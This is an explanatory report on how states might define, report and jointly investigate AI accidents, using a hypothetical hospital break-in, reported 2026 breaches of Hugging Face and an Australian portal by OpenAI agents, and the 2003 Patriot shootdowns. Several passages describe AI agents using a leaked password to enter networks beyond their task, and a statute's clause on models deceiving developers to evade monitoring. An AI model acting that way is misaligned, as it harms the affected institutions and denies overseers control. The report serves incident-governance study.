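# Shared Definitions and Joint Investigation of AI Accidents Between States

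## Why an AI accident can become a problem between states

An AI system developed in one country can cause unintended harm in another, whose government may mistake the harm for an attack. Since the early 2020s, researchers and, more recently, governments have proposed ways to stop such a mistake from growing into a conflict. They want states, militaries and AI companies to agree on what counts as an AI incident or accident, investigate these events to a common standard, and warn each other in time.

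Suppose a company in one country is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. The company asks it a question about hospital waiting times abroad that no public page answers. The agent finds a password left in a public code file, uses it to log in to a hospital network in a second country, and searches one machine after another for the figures. That night, the hospital's technicians see thousands of commands coming from rented servers in a third country. They disconnect the network as a precaution, but this also cuts off patient records, and ambulances have to go to other towns. By morning, the second country's ministers have a few hours to decide whether their country is under attack.

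Technical evidence alone cannot settle whether an AI agent that shut down a hospital did so by accident or on another state's orders. An intelligence service that wanted to cripple hospitals could use the same kind of agent, the same rented servers and the same password. The traces may reveal that software typed the commands, but not who started the software or why. When AI agents broke into the American AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff could tell that an autonomous agent was at work but not which model drove it, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The models belonged to OpenAI, which linked them to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Ministers dealing with a closed hospital would have to decide how to respond sooner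 than that.

They can wait, at the risk that a real attack spreads to more hospitals. Or they can respond by expelling diplomats, breaking into the servers in return, or putting forces on alert. But the government of the first country may never have heard of the test. Its officials would then see another state making hostile moves for no reason they know of, and would have to decide by evening how to respond.

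The hospital example is plausible. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the American broadcaster VOA that the United States and China would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. He gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

### Naming the event, explaining it, giving warning

In a case like this, the states have to agree on what to call the event, someone has to find out why it happened, and one state has to inform the other before the other draws its own conclusions.

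The other two tasks depend on naming the event. In the hospital case, the company's government might classify the break-in as a failed software test, or at worst a matter for the police, while the hospital's government classifies it as a breach of sovereignty. Both descriptions fit the same log files. An *AI incident*, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system helps cause harm. An *AI accident* is an incident whose harm the people responsible for the system did not intend. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. If officials on both sides agree on such terms beforehand, they can convey a good deal in a two-line message. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations from 2026, notes that the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures to fall back on.

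A *post-mortem* is a structured investigation after an incident that establishes what happened and why, so as to prevent a repeat. Engineers write them mainly for their own use. Between states, they can also support a government's claim that an attack was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, so the claim alone proves little. Evidence that is hard to fake could make it believable, such as the instruction the tester gave the agent, the record of every command, and the dated test plan. Gathering this evidence takes time. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, but OpenAI did not publish its 37-page technical post-mortem until 26 August, the same day as a 91-page analysis by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

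A warning has to go out within hours, before the investigation is finished, when the sender knows very little. The sender can say only that the agent belongs to a company in its country, that the company has switched it off, that no official ordered what it did, and whom to call. If the investigation doesn't confirm those statements, the other government will trust the next warning less. The two governments also need a *notification threshold*, the test for whether one state tells another about an incident. A very low threshold would overload the line with trivial reports, and a very high one might exclude the hospital case.

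*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue with nearly the same division of labour. It would have four functions: shared definitions, notification procedures, joint review after an incident, and a routine exchange of information on risks and on each country's domestic rules. The routine exchange can also help in a crisis, because officials who have exchanged information every few months will interpret an odd message differently from officials who have never spoken.

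### Agents, and the companies that build them

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after producing an answer, an *AI agent* runs in a loop. A language model receives a goal and writes a command, other software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. This can go on for thousands of steps with little or no human direction. The accident in the hospital case happened because the person who starts an agent chooses the goal and some limits, but not the steps. Nobody at the company decided to enter a foreign network; the agent did so while working toward an answer.

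Testing widens the gap. Developers usually run their tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, but the isolation can fail. Some tests also use weaker safeguards than a finished product has, because the developer wants to learn what the model can do. OpenAI says it reduced safeguards for this reason in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that the company never meant to release, and a foreign government cannot take into account a system that only its developer knows exists.

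A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American examples; Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are Chinese ones. Much of the writing on this subject concerns the United States and China because most of the few frontier developers are there, but their models can cause harm in any country. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal while researching public medical spending. Australia and the United States are allies, and the prime minister directed his anger at the company. If the two countries had been rivals, Australia would probably have suspected the US government first.

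### Measures that do not depend on trust

Rival states have dealt with misread signals before by developing *confidence-building measures*, which are steps such as notices, hotlines or rules of conduct that lower the risk of misreading each other. The standard example is advance notice of a military exercise. A neighbour that received the dates a month earlier has less reason to mistake moving tanks for an invasion, even though the notice does not reduce the number of tanks.

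The best-known hotline was set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis the year before had shown Washington and Moscow that ordinary diplomacy was too slow for nuclear weapons. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington was still handing its messages to a telegraph runner, according to a proposal for a similar "AI hotline" on the legal-affairs site Lawfare. The proposal covers both civilian and military systems, and it presents an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents over existing hotlines as an acceptable alternative.

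Washington and Beijing seem able to set up an alert system, despite sceptics' objection that such measures need trust the two governments lack. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says an alert system does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both sides are vulnerable to the same things. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies says in the same article that the measure is easily within reach, but he doubts that officials would use it, and no agreement can make them answer a call.

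### Why the work needs companies as well as governments

Hotlines like the one set up in 1963 connect governments. That was enough for nuclear missiles because governments owned them, but frontier models belong to companies. Nearly all the evidence that would distinguish an accident from an attack is on the company's servers: the tester's instruction, the log of commands, and the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. The few people who can interpret this evidence also work at the company. The victim has only its own records. Hugging Face used more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in to reconstruct the attack in detail, but they did not reveal who owned the agent. Australia's investigators likewise relied on technical information from OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

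A government therefore cannot warn anyone until a company has warned it. Paul Triolo, who advises businesses on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other. An international warning system should not rely on goodwill alone, because companies have reasons to delay reporting. Their engineers want to be sure of the facts, and their lawyers can foresee the legal consequences of an admission. The Australian task force, for example, is examining whether the actions of OpenAI's agent amount to a criminal offence by the company.

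Companies also cannot do the whole job themselves. OpenAI notified Australia by emailing a public mailbox, 84 days after the break-in by the count in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). A better address would have saved days, but the company still could not have answered the question that matters most between rivals, which is whether a government was behind the event. A company can say that its own staff ordered no attack, but it cannot speak for its country's intelligence services, and a foreign defence minister would have little reason to believe it if it tried. The assurance that no government was involved has to come from a government, over a channel where both sides know who is speaking.

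Some events also leave no trace at any developer. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of influence campaigns run by states, where no company's systems produced a signal and only national intelligence and investigative journalism uncovered the campaigns. Companies therefore have to tell governments what an agent did, and governments have to tell companies what a hostile state is doing with the companies' models.

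People who work on the subject have accepted for some time that the private sector needs to be involved. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that most developers of large general-purpose models are outside government and that many measures will need to involve more than diplomats. Godek and Elmgren would include industry and cybersecurity representatives in the working groups of their dialogue. The governments have been slower to follow, at least in public. The Straits Times lists private-sector involvement as missing from the alert system that Washington proposed in September 2026.

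Militaries are the hardest partners to bring in because they keep their records secret, with good reason. If a log explains why a targeting system failed, an enemy could use it to make the system fail again, so rules that suit a software company will need adapting for an air force. The public usually learns of such events from leaks. In one case, unnamed sources told CNN that an American intelligence report, written with the help of a chatbot, had wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components for Iran. Warplanes were already in the air when officials noticed the error. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged 'nuclear' cargo* adds that neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command concerned answered CNN's questions, and that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. Outsiders could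 not begin a post-mortem without knowing that.

### Where the idea came from

Most of the ideas behind shared definitions and joint investigation of AI accidents are older than modern AI. Aviation investigators have long studied crashes to prevent the next one, and after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 states agreed to a convention that requires them to notify each other of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross a border. Around 2020 researchers began to collect AI incidents in public databases, largely from press reports, reasoning that developers who cannot look up past failures will repeat them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, later built its own incident monitor, and the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) supplied definitions as groundwork for a common reporting framework.

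The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, approached the subject through military AI. Its January 2021 report, CNAS (2021), explored confidence-building measures based on interests that all countries share. A later commentary, CNAS (2022), warned that weapon systems on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. It noted that the United States and China still required a human decision in nuclear command, but not in the shipboard defences that a naval confrontation might involve. By 2023 the CSET workshop was applying confidence-building measures to civilian models, with crisis hotlines and incident sharing at the top of its list.

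AI accidents concern both safety engineers, who ask why a system failed, and arms-control specialists, who ask how the other state will interpret the failure. The two professions use different vocabularies, which accounts for a fair part of the confusion over terms.

As of December 2026, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have only an outline agreement on AI incidents. They agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting them, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). By mid-November, no public statement had specified what counts as reportable, who would staff the line or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)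 reports that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

### Two meanings of "escalation"

*Escalation* causes more trouble than any other term because it has two meanings. In writing about war, it means that a conflict between states grows more intense, as when Lawfare recommends a hotline against "unintended escalation". In incident management, it means passing a matter up to somebody with more authority. When TechRadar faults OpenAI for "sluggish escalation", it means that the company was slow to tell senior people in Canberra. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* uses "escalation points" in the same sense, for moments when a report should be passed upward. A reader who confuses the two meanings will get the advice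 backwards, because passing an incident up quickly is one way to keep a conflict from intensifying. Here, *escalation* means only that a conflict between states grows more intense, and *notification* means passing an incident to a higher authority.

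## What counts as an AI incident

The term "AI incident" is recent, and people have defined it for different purposes. Database editors wanted a record of past failures, while legislators had to decide which events a company must report. Two rival governments need a definition that officials on both sides will apply to the same events, and the existing definitions are the obvious starting point. All of them describe events in which an AI system causes harm or might cause it. They differ on whether the harm has to happen, how bad it must be, how directly the system must cause it, how to count it, and how much certainty they require.

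### The definitions

In the OECD's definition, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the electoral system;
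- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss.

A *serious AI incident* involves a death, serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, or a serious form of the other harms. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and the OECD includes near misses in this category. The OECD also counts deliberate misuse as a form of use, so an attack carried out with an AI agent is an AI incident, as is a software failure. Two governments can therefore agree that an event was an AI incident without agreeing on whether it was deliberate.

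The AI Incident Database is a public collection built largely from press reports. It held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues described its editing rules in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. One early entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which could have killed somebody. The editors put harm that has not yet occurred or been detected in a separate category, "issues", which they plan to align with the OECD's category of hazards.

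The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's final wording in its comparison of the main definitions. The Act never defines "incident" on its own, although its definition of a serious incident uses the word.

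California's law of September 2025 on frontier models, known as SB 53, uses the term *critical safety incident*. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
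- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity of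 the US federal government does not count.

New York copied the four situations almost word for word into its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). An earlier version instead set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, as Sidhu and colleagues note. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

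### How bad, how close and how certain

Small differences in wording can decide whether the hospital break-in counts. Suppose the hospital's network comes back after a day and no patient suffers. The event is still an AI incident under the OECD's definition, because it disrupted critical infrastructure. It does not meet the EU's infrastructure test, which requires the disruption to be irreversible. It might still qualify under the EU's fundamental rights clause if the agent read patient records in breach of European data protection law. That clause does not require the breach to be serious, whereas the OECD's definition of a serious incident does. California's definition covers the event only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

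Now suppose that a patient dies in an ambulance on its way to another town. The event then meets the EU's definition, because an indirect link is enough. Under California law, the question is whether loss of control of a frontier model caused the death. The law does not define "loss of control" or specify whether the link holds if the hospital's own technicians caused the diversion by disconnecting the network. A California court would have to settle these questions, but no court could settle them for two foreign ministries disputing the same death.

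It can also be impossible to link the harm to the AI system. Paeth and colleagues point out that calling the system a cause means saying the harm would not have happened without it, and the evidence for that may not exist. Logs can be incomplete, destroyed or corrupted. The database's editors therefore accept allegations, which suits a research collection that can correct an entry later. A foreign government needs more than an allegation before it acts, but warnings have to be issued before there is proof.

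In New York, a developer's duty to report begins when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. California's duty begins when the developer discovers the incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets this to mean that the incident must definitely have happened. New York's test is the better model for warnings between states, because a developer usually has grounds to suspect an incident well before it can explain it.

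### Whether near misses should count

The usual argument for counting near misses comes from aviation. According to the AI Incident Database, an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns a crew member. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry habitually examines its own failures, according to the database. Decades of better equipment and training also contributed, so the figure is not a measure of how much near-miss reports helped. The reasoning for these reports is still sound, because whether a fire burns anyone is partly luck, and an investigator who waits for an injury learns what caused the fire later than necessary.

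(The aviation terms are also a trap for negotiators. To an air-safety investigator, "incident" suggests that nobody died and little was damaged. To an official trained on the OECD's definitions, it means that harm occurred.)

Rival states have another reason, besides learning from them, to count near misses as incidents. A near miss can frighten the other side as much as a collision would. If an uncrewed boat turns towards a warship and then turns away at the last moment, the warship's crew is unharmed but has good reason to report a hostile act. Under a definition that requires harm, the boat's owner has no incident to report just when an explanation would help most.

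The first argument against counting near misses as AI incidents is that the boundary between a near miss and a realised incident is unclear, which Sidhu and colleagues list among their open problems. To call something a near miss, someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise, and the operator who makes that judgement often has an interest in the answer. Such judgements are tolerable in a database but harder to accept in a law such as New York's, under which a large developer that fails to report an incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

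A second problem is that near misses are hard to detect, because there is often no victim to report them, or none who knows about them. In one analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. If monitors miss that many failures, they will miss many near misses too, and fewer people will notice them. Other high-risk industries routinely watch for near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A rule that relied on near-miss reports would in practice depend on what companies chose to look for and disclose.

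The volume of reports is also a difficulty, as it would be with a very low notification threshold. Developers already need people to sort real problems from false alarms in their own monitoring.

These objections are much stronger against a general duty to report anything that might have gone wrong than against a short list of specific events. California's deception clause, for example, requires no injury but describes a particular kind of behaviour that a developer can recognise. Two navies could similarly define a reportable event for uncrewed vessels by specifying a distance. The database's "near harm" is also much narrower than the OECD's "hazard", because a near miss is a specific event that stopped short of harm, while a hazard can be an ongoing circumstance. Governments could therefore include near misses in a warning agreement without including every hazard.

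### One incident or a million

A plane crash is clearly one event, but software can fail in the same way for many people at once. A translation system that produces an offensive sentence for one user will produce it for others, and a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely makes mistakes.

It is similarly hard to say when an incident begins and ends. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations, since many children went into foster care. An editor could defensibly record one incident or one for each family, but the two choices produce very different statistics.

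The database classes a further event as a *variant* if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as an incident already on file. The OECD chose the phrase "series of events" partly because smaller incidents could add up to a serious one. Neither gives a rule for when separate events should be counted together.

Whether harm meets a law's numerical threshold can depend on how losses are grouped into incidents. If an unsupervised AI agent tricks two million people into paying $600 each, the total loss is $1.2 billion. That exceeds California's $1 billion threshold if the deceptions count as a single incident, but if each one is a separate incident, the largest loss is $600 and none meets the threshold. The statute uses the words "single incident" but gives no rule for telling one incident from many.

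How incidents are counted also affects diplomacy. Suppose an agent enters thirty networks in one foreign country overnight while working on a single task. Thirty separate notices would look like a campaign of attacks. One notice that names the common cause and lists the thirty networks would be more accurate and much less alarming, but the sender can write it only after someone has found that cause.

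### Five test events

The table applies the wording of each definition to five events. No regulator or court has ruled on these events, so the answers are interpretations of the texts. "No" means the event falls outside the definition, though another law may cover it.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters an outside system but damages nothing | Hazard; an incident if it broke privacy law | Incident if harm came close, otherwise an issue | No, unless it broke EU law on fundamental rights | No, unless it also deceived its developer |
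| A model deceives its developer | Hazard, if harm could plausibly follow | Usually an issue | No | Yes, if it subverted controls or monitoring outside a test for deception and materially raised catastrophic risk |
| An uncrewed boat narrowly misses a warship | Hazard, as a near miss | Incident | No | No |
| Millions of small harms share one cause | Incident, possibly a serious one | One incident with variants, or many incidents | Unclear, unless the harms break EU law on fundamental rights | Only for the listed kinds of conduct, and only if the harms form a single incident |
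| A targeting aid misidentifies a building | Hazard if someone catches the error; serious incident if people die | Incident | No, because military systems are exempt | No |

None of the five events is an incident under every definition. The boat case may be the most dangerous for relations between two states, but neither set of laws covers it. That is reasonable for laws that protect the public from companies, but a government that takes its list of reportable events from domestic AI law cannot assume that the list includes the military cases.

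Under California law, whether deception during a test counts as an incident depends partly on the test's purpose. The law exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit" deceptive behaviour, so the exemption would probably not apply if an agent hid its actions from its developer during a test of hacking skill. The law's wording would still leave the developer to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

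Under the OECD's definitions, the same error by the targeting aid is a hazard if an officer catches it and an incident if it leads to a missile strike. When an American intelligence report wrongly placed nuclear components on a Chinese ship, officials caught the error in time, so the episode counts as a hazard, though most people in Beijing would have found that term strange.

California's law limits its definition of catastrophic risk to three kinds of conduct, and giving bad advice is not one of them. A chatbot whose bad financial advice cost its users $1 billion would therefore fall outside the definition, even if the law counted their many small losses together.

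### How wide "hazard" becomes

The OECD's incident monitor sorts news reports about AI into incidents, hazards and "complementary information" (background such as policy news). It publishes an AI-generated explanation with each label, and the OECD warns that the content does not represent its official views. The labels show how the word "hazard" is applied to daily news.

HD Hyundai, a South Korean shipbuilder, signed agreements with the American defence company Anduril and the American Bureau of Shipping to develop uncrewed vessels. According to the OECD's *HD Hyundai Expands AI-Powered Unmanned Naval Vessel Collaboration in the US*, the monitor labelled this a hazard on the grounds that developing such systems could plausibly lead to injury, disruption or violations of human rights. No vessel had malfunctioned, and the agreements also covered certification rules meant to make autonomous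 vessels safer.

In May 2026, newspapers reported that the United States and China were considering formal talks on AI risks. The OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026) records that the monitor labelled this a hazard as well. Among the individual articles, the Wall Street Journal's report counted as a hazard, while a report in Mint, an Indian newspaper, counted as complementary information. Their headlines were identical apart from spelling and punctuation.

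Part of the problem is poor sorting. Talks about a danger are not a hazard, and a careful human editor would probably have filed all the articles as background. The hazard label on the shipbuilding agreements is harder to dismiss because it follows from the OECD's definition, which covers any circumstance in which the *development* of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. "Plausibly" sets such a low bar that this includes nearly every weapon that uses AI. That breadth does no damage in a research tool, because the OECD leaves each country to decide which hazards to address. But the definition would be useless as a test for when to warn another state, because two rivals that applied it literally would have to notify each other of nearly every AI weapons contract.

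### What rivals already share

American and Chinese institutions worry about many of the same AI risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the main American sources was an executive order that the Trump administration has since revoked. Even if the overlap remains, officials cannot use a shared worry about unreliable systems to decide whether a particular failure warrants a call to the other government.

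The most sustained work on vocabulary comes from an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Participants noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions of key terms, which kept them from understanding each other precisely (Brookings, 2025). They began publishing a glossary in August 2024. It consists of two glossaries side by side, one by each team, though press accounts call it shared. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams deliberately avoided lowest-common-denominator definitions. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the exercise was "about understanding why we define things differently".

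The entries on *loss of control* show why this is worth doing. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines the phrase to mean that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese text, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), notes that Chinese literature has no established definition and proposes that control is lost when either humans cannot effectively oversee the system and intervene, or the system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended. The second condition makes this definition much broader. If the hospital agent pursued its question into a foreign network but stopped as soon as a technician switched it off, it was out of control by the Chinese definition and arguably not by the American one. A message from Beijing reporting a "loss of control" would sound far more serious in Washington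 than its author might have meant.

American definitions also differ from one another. California sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The American half of the glossary defines it as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population (nearly 70 million people in the United States), or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable.

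The American half of the glossary has no entry for "incident", "accident" or "hazard". The closest is "out of control AI-powered military crisis", whose definition partly describes governments that have little confidence that they can tell whether the other side's escalatory actions are intentional. The term fits the danger well, but it applies only once a crisis has begun, which is too late for a warning. The two teams discussed 20 risk terms in February 2025 and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). A further session on "incident" and "near miss" would be a modest addition to this work.

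Chinese officials already have a term to start from, the *emergency*, or sudden incident (*tufa shijian*). The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, as printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), applies it to events that happen suddenly, that "cause or may cause" serious harm to society, and that require an emergency response. Possible harm is enough, as it is for an OECD hazard, but the harm must be serious and the event sudden, so the term would be a poor fit for a few million small losses spread over a year.

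The plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accident disasters, public health events and "social security" events, which include crime, terrorism and incidents involving foreigners. Its list of accident disasters includes network, data and information security incidents but does not mention AI. Elsewhere, the plan puts "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chinese planners evidently regard an AI emergency as possible, but it is unclear from the categories where one would go. A break-in by a foreign company's AI agent could be classed as a network security incident, which is an accident disaster, or as an incident involving foreigners, which is a social security event. The Chinese word *anquan* does not resolve the ambiguity, because it means both "security" and "safety".

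TC260, the body that sets China's cybersecurity standards, issued more detailed guidance in September 2025. Its guide for generative AI services grades incidents by the importance of the service and its data, the business losses and the harm to society, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guide also covers "content security" incidents, meaning those involving harmful or illegal information, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reports. A chatbot answer that would be ordinary speech in the United States could therefore be a security incident in China. The newsletter adds that the guide does not explicitly address the risks of frontier models, which are the risks most likely to lead the two governments to contact each other.

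The word "major" can cause misunderstanding between American and Chinese officials. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), CISS deputy director Xiao Qian calls for stronger channels for "major AI incidents". American law gives that phrase no fixed meaning. But China's Emergency Response Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), divides accident disasters into four grades, and "major" (*zhongda*) is the usual English name for the second highest. An American who offers to report major incidents may mean any serious ones, while a Chinese official may wonder whether the offer also covers the highest grade.

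## When an incident is an accident

When an AI agent shuts down a hospital in another country, that country's government wants to know above all whether somebody intended it. An incident is ordinarily considered an accident if nobody responsible for the system intended the harm. This test can be hard to apply to an AI system because several people share responsibility for it and each may have intended something different.

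### Whose intention, and to do what

An event counts as an accident only if nobody who controlled the AI system intended the harm. Those in control include the developer who trains the model, the operator who gives it a task and, in an armed force, the commander who authorises the operator. If a criminal gang rents a company's agent and uses it to attack a hospital, the event is misuse, because the gang intended harm even though the developer did not. A cyberattack that a rogue officer launches without orders is not an accident either. The officer's government can truthfully say that it did not order the attack, but not that the attack was an accident, and a message to another government should keep those two claims separate.

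The test also leaves open whether the act, the target or the harm must have been unintended. A hunter who shoots a hiker he took for a deer intended to fire but mistook the target. A spy who breaks into a hospital's network to copy a file and unintentionally crashes the network chose both the act and the target. Most people would call the shooting an accident, but few governments would accept that word for the outage from the spy's employer, because the break-in itself was hostile. The outage still passes the ordinary test, so the definition must also require that nobody in control of the system meant to act against the victim.

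AI researchers often define accidents by the system's behaviour. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings, and misuse risks as those from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they have malicious motives. But a system can behave as designed and still cause harm that nobody wanted. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) says that an autonomous weapon may follow its programming exactly and do something its commander would not have wanted a soldier to do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) says more generally that many accidents happen while every part of a system works as intended. An investigator who finds no malfunction has therefore not shown that anyone intended the harm.

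### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot's software classifies approaching objects and, in automatic mode, can fire at them unless a person intervenes. The system predates modern machine learning, but the AI Incident Database lists one of the shootdowns.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile system misclassified a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's display showed the missile coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

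The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq, and the descending jet happened to match them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could not see the wider airspace picture. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

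Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

Accounts differ on what people intended in the F/A-18 case. Hawley (2017) worked as a psychologist on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He writes in *Patriot Wars* that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screens, and a battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the jet.

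US Central Command's published summary gives a different sequence, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and became more confident as their reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch.

According to Hawley, nobody decided to fire, while Central Command's account is that somebody did but had the wrong target. The event is an accident in both accounts, but each calls for a different fix. Even though the investigators and the crews belonged to the same armed forces, no agreed account of the decision emerged. An investigator from a rival state would have had far less information.

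The inquiries treated blame as a separate matter. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement, a recommendation Hawley thought unjust. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. The British junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the Tornado's loss, "like most aircraft accidents", had no single cause. Officials in both countries called the result an accident even though the soldiers had fired on purpose.

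### Causes behind the last mistake

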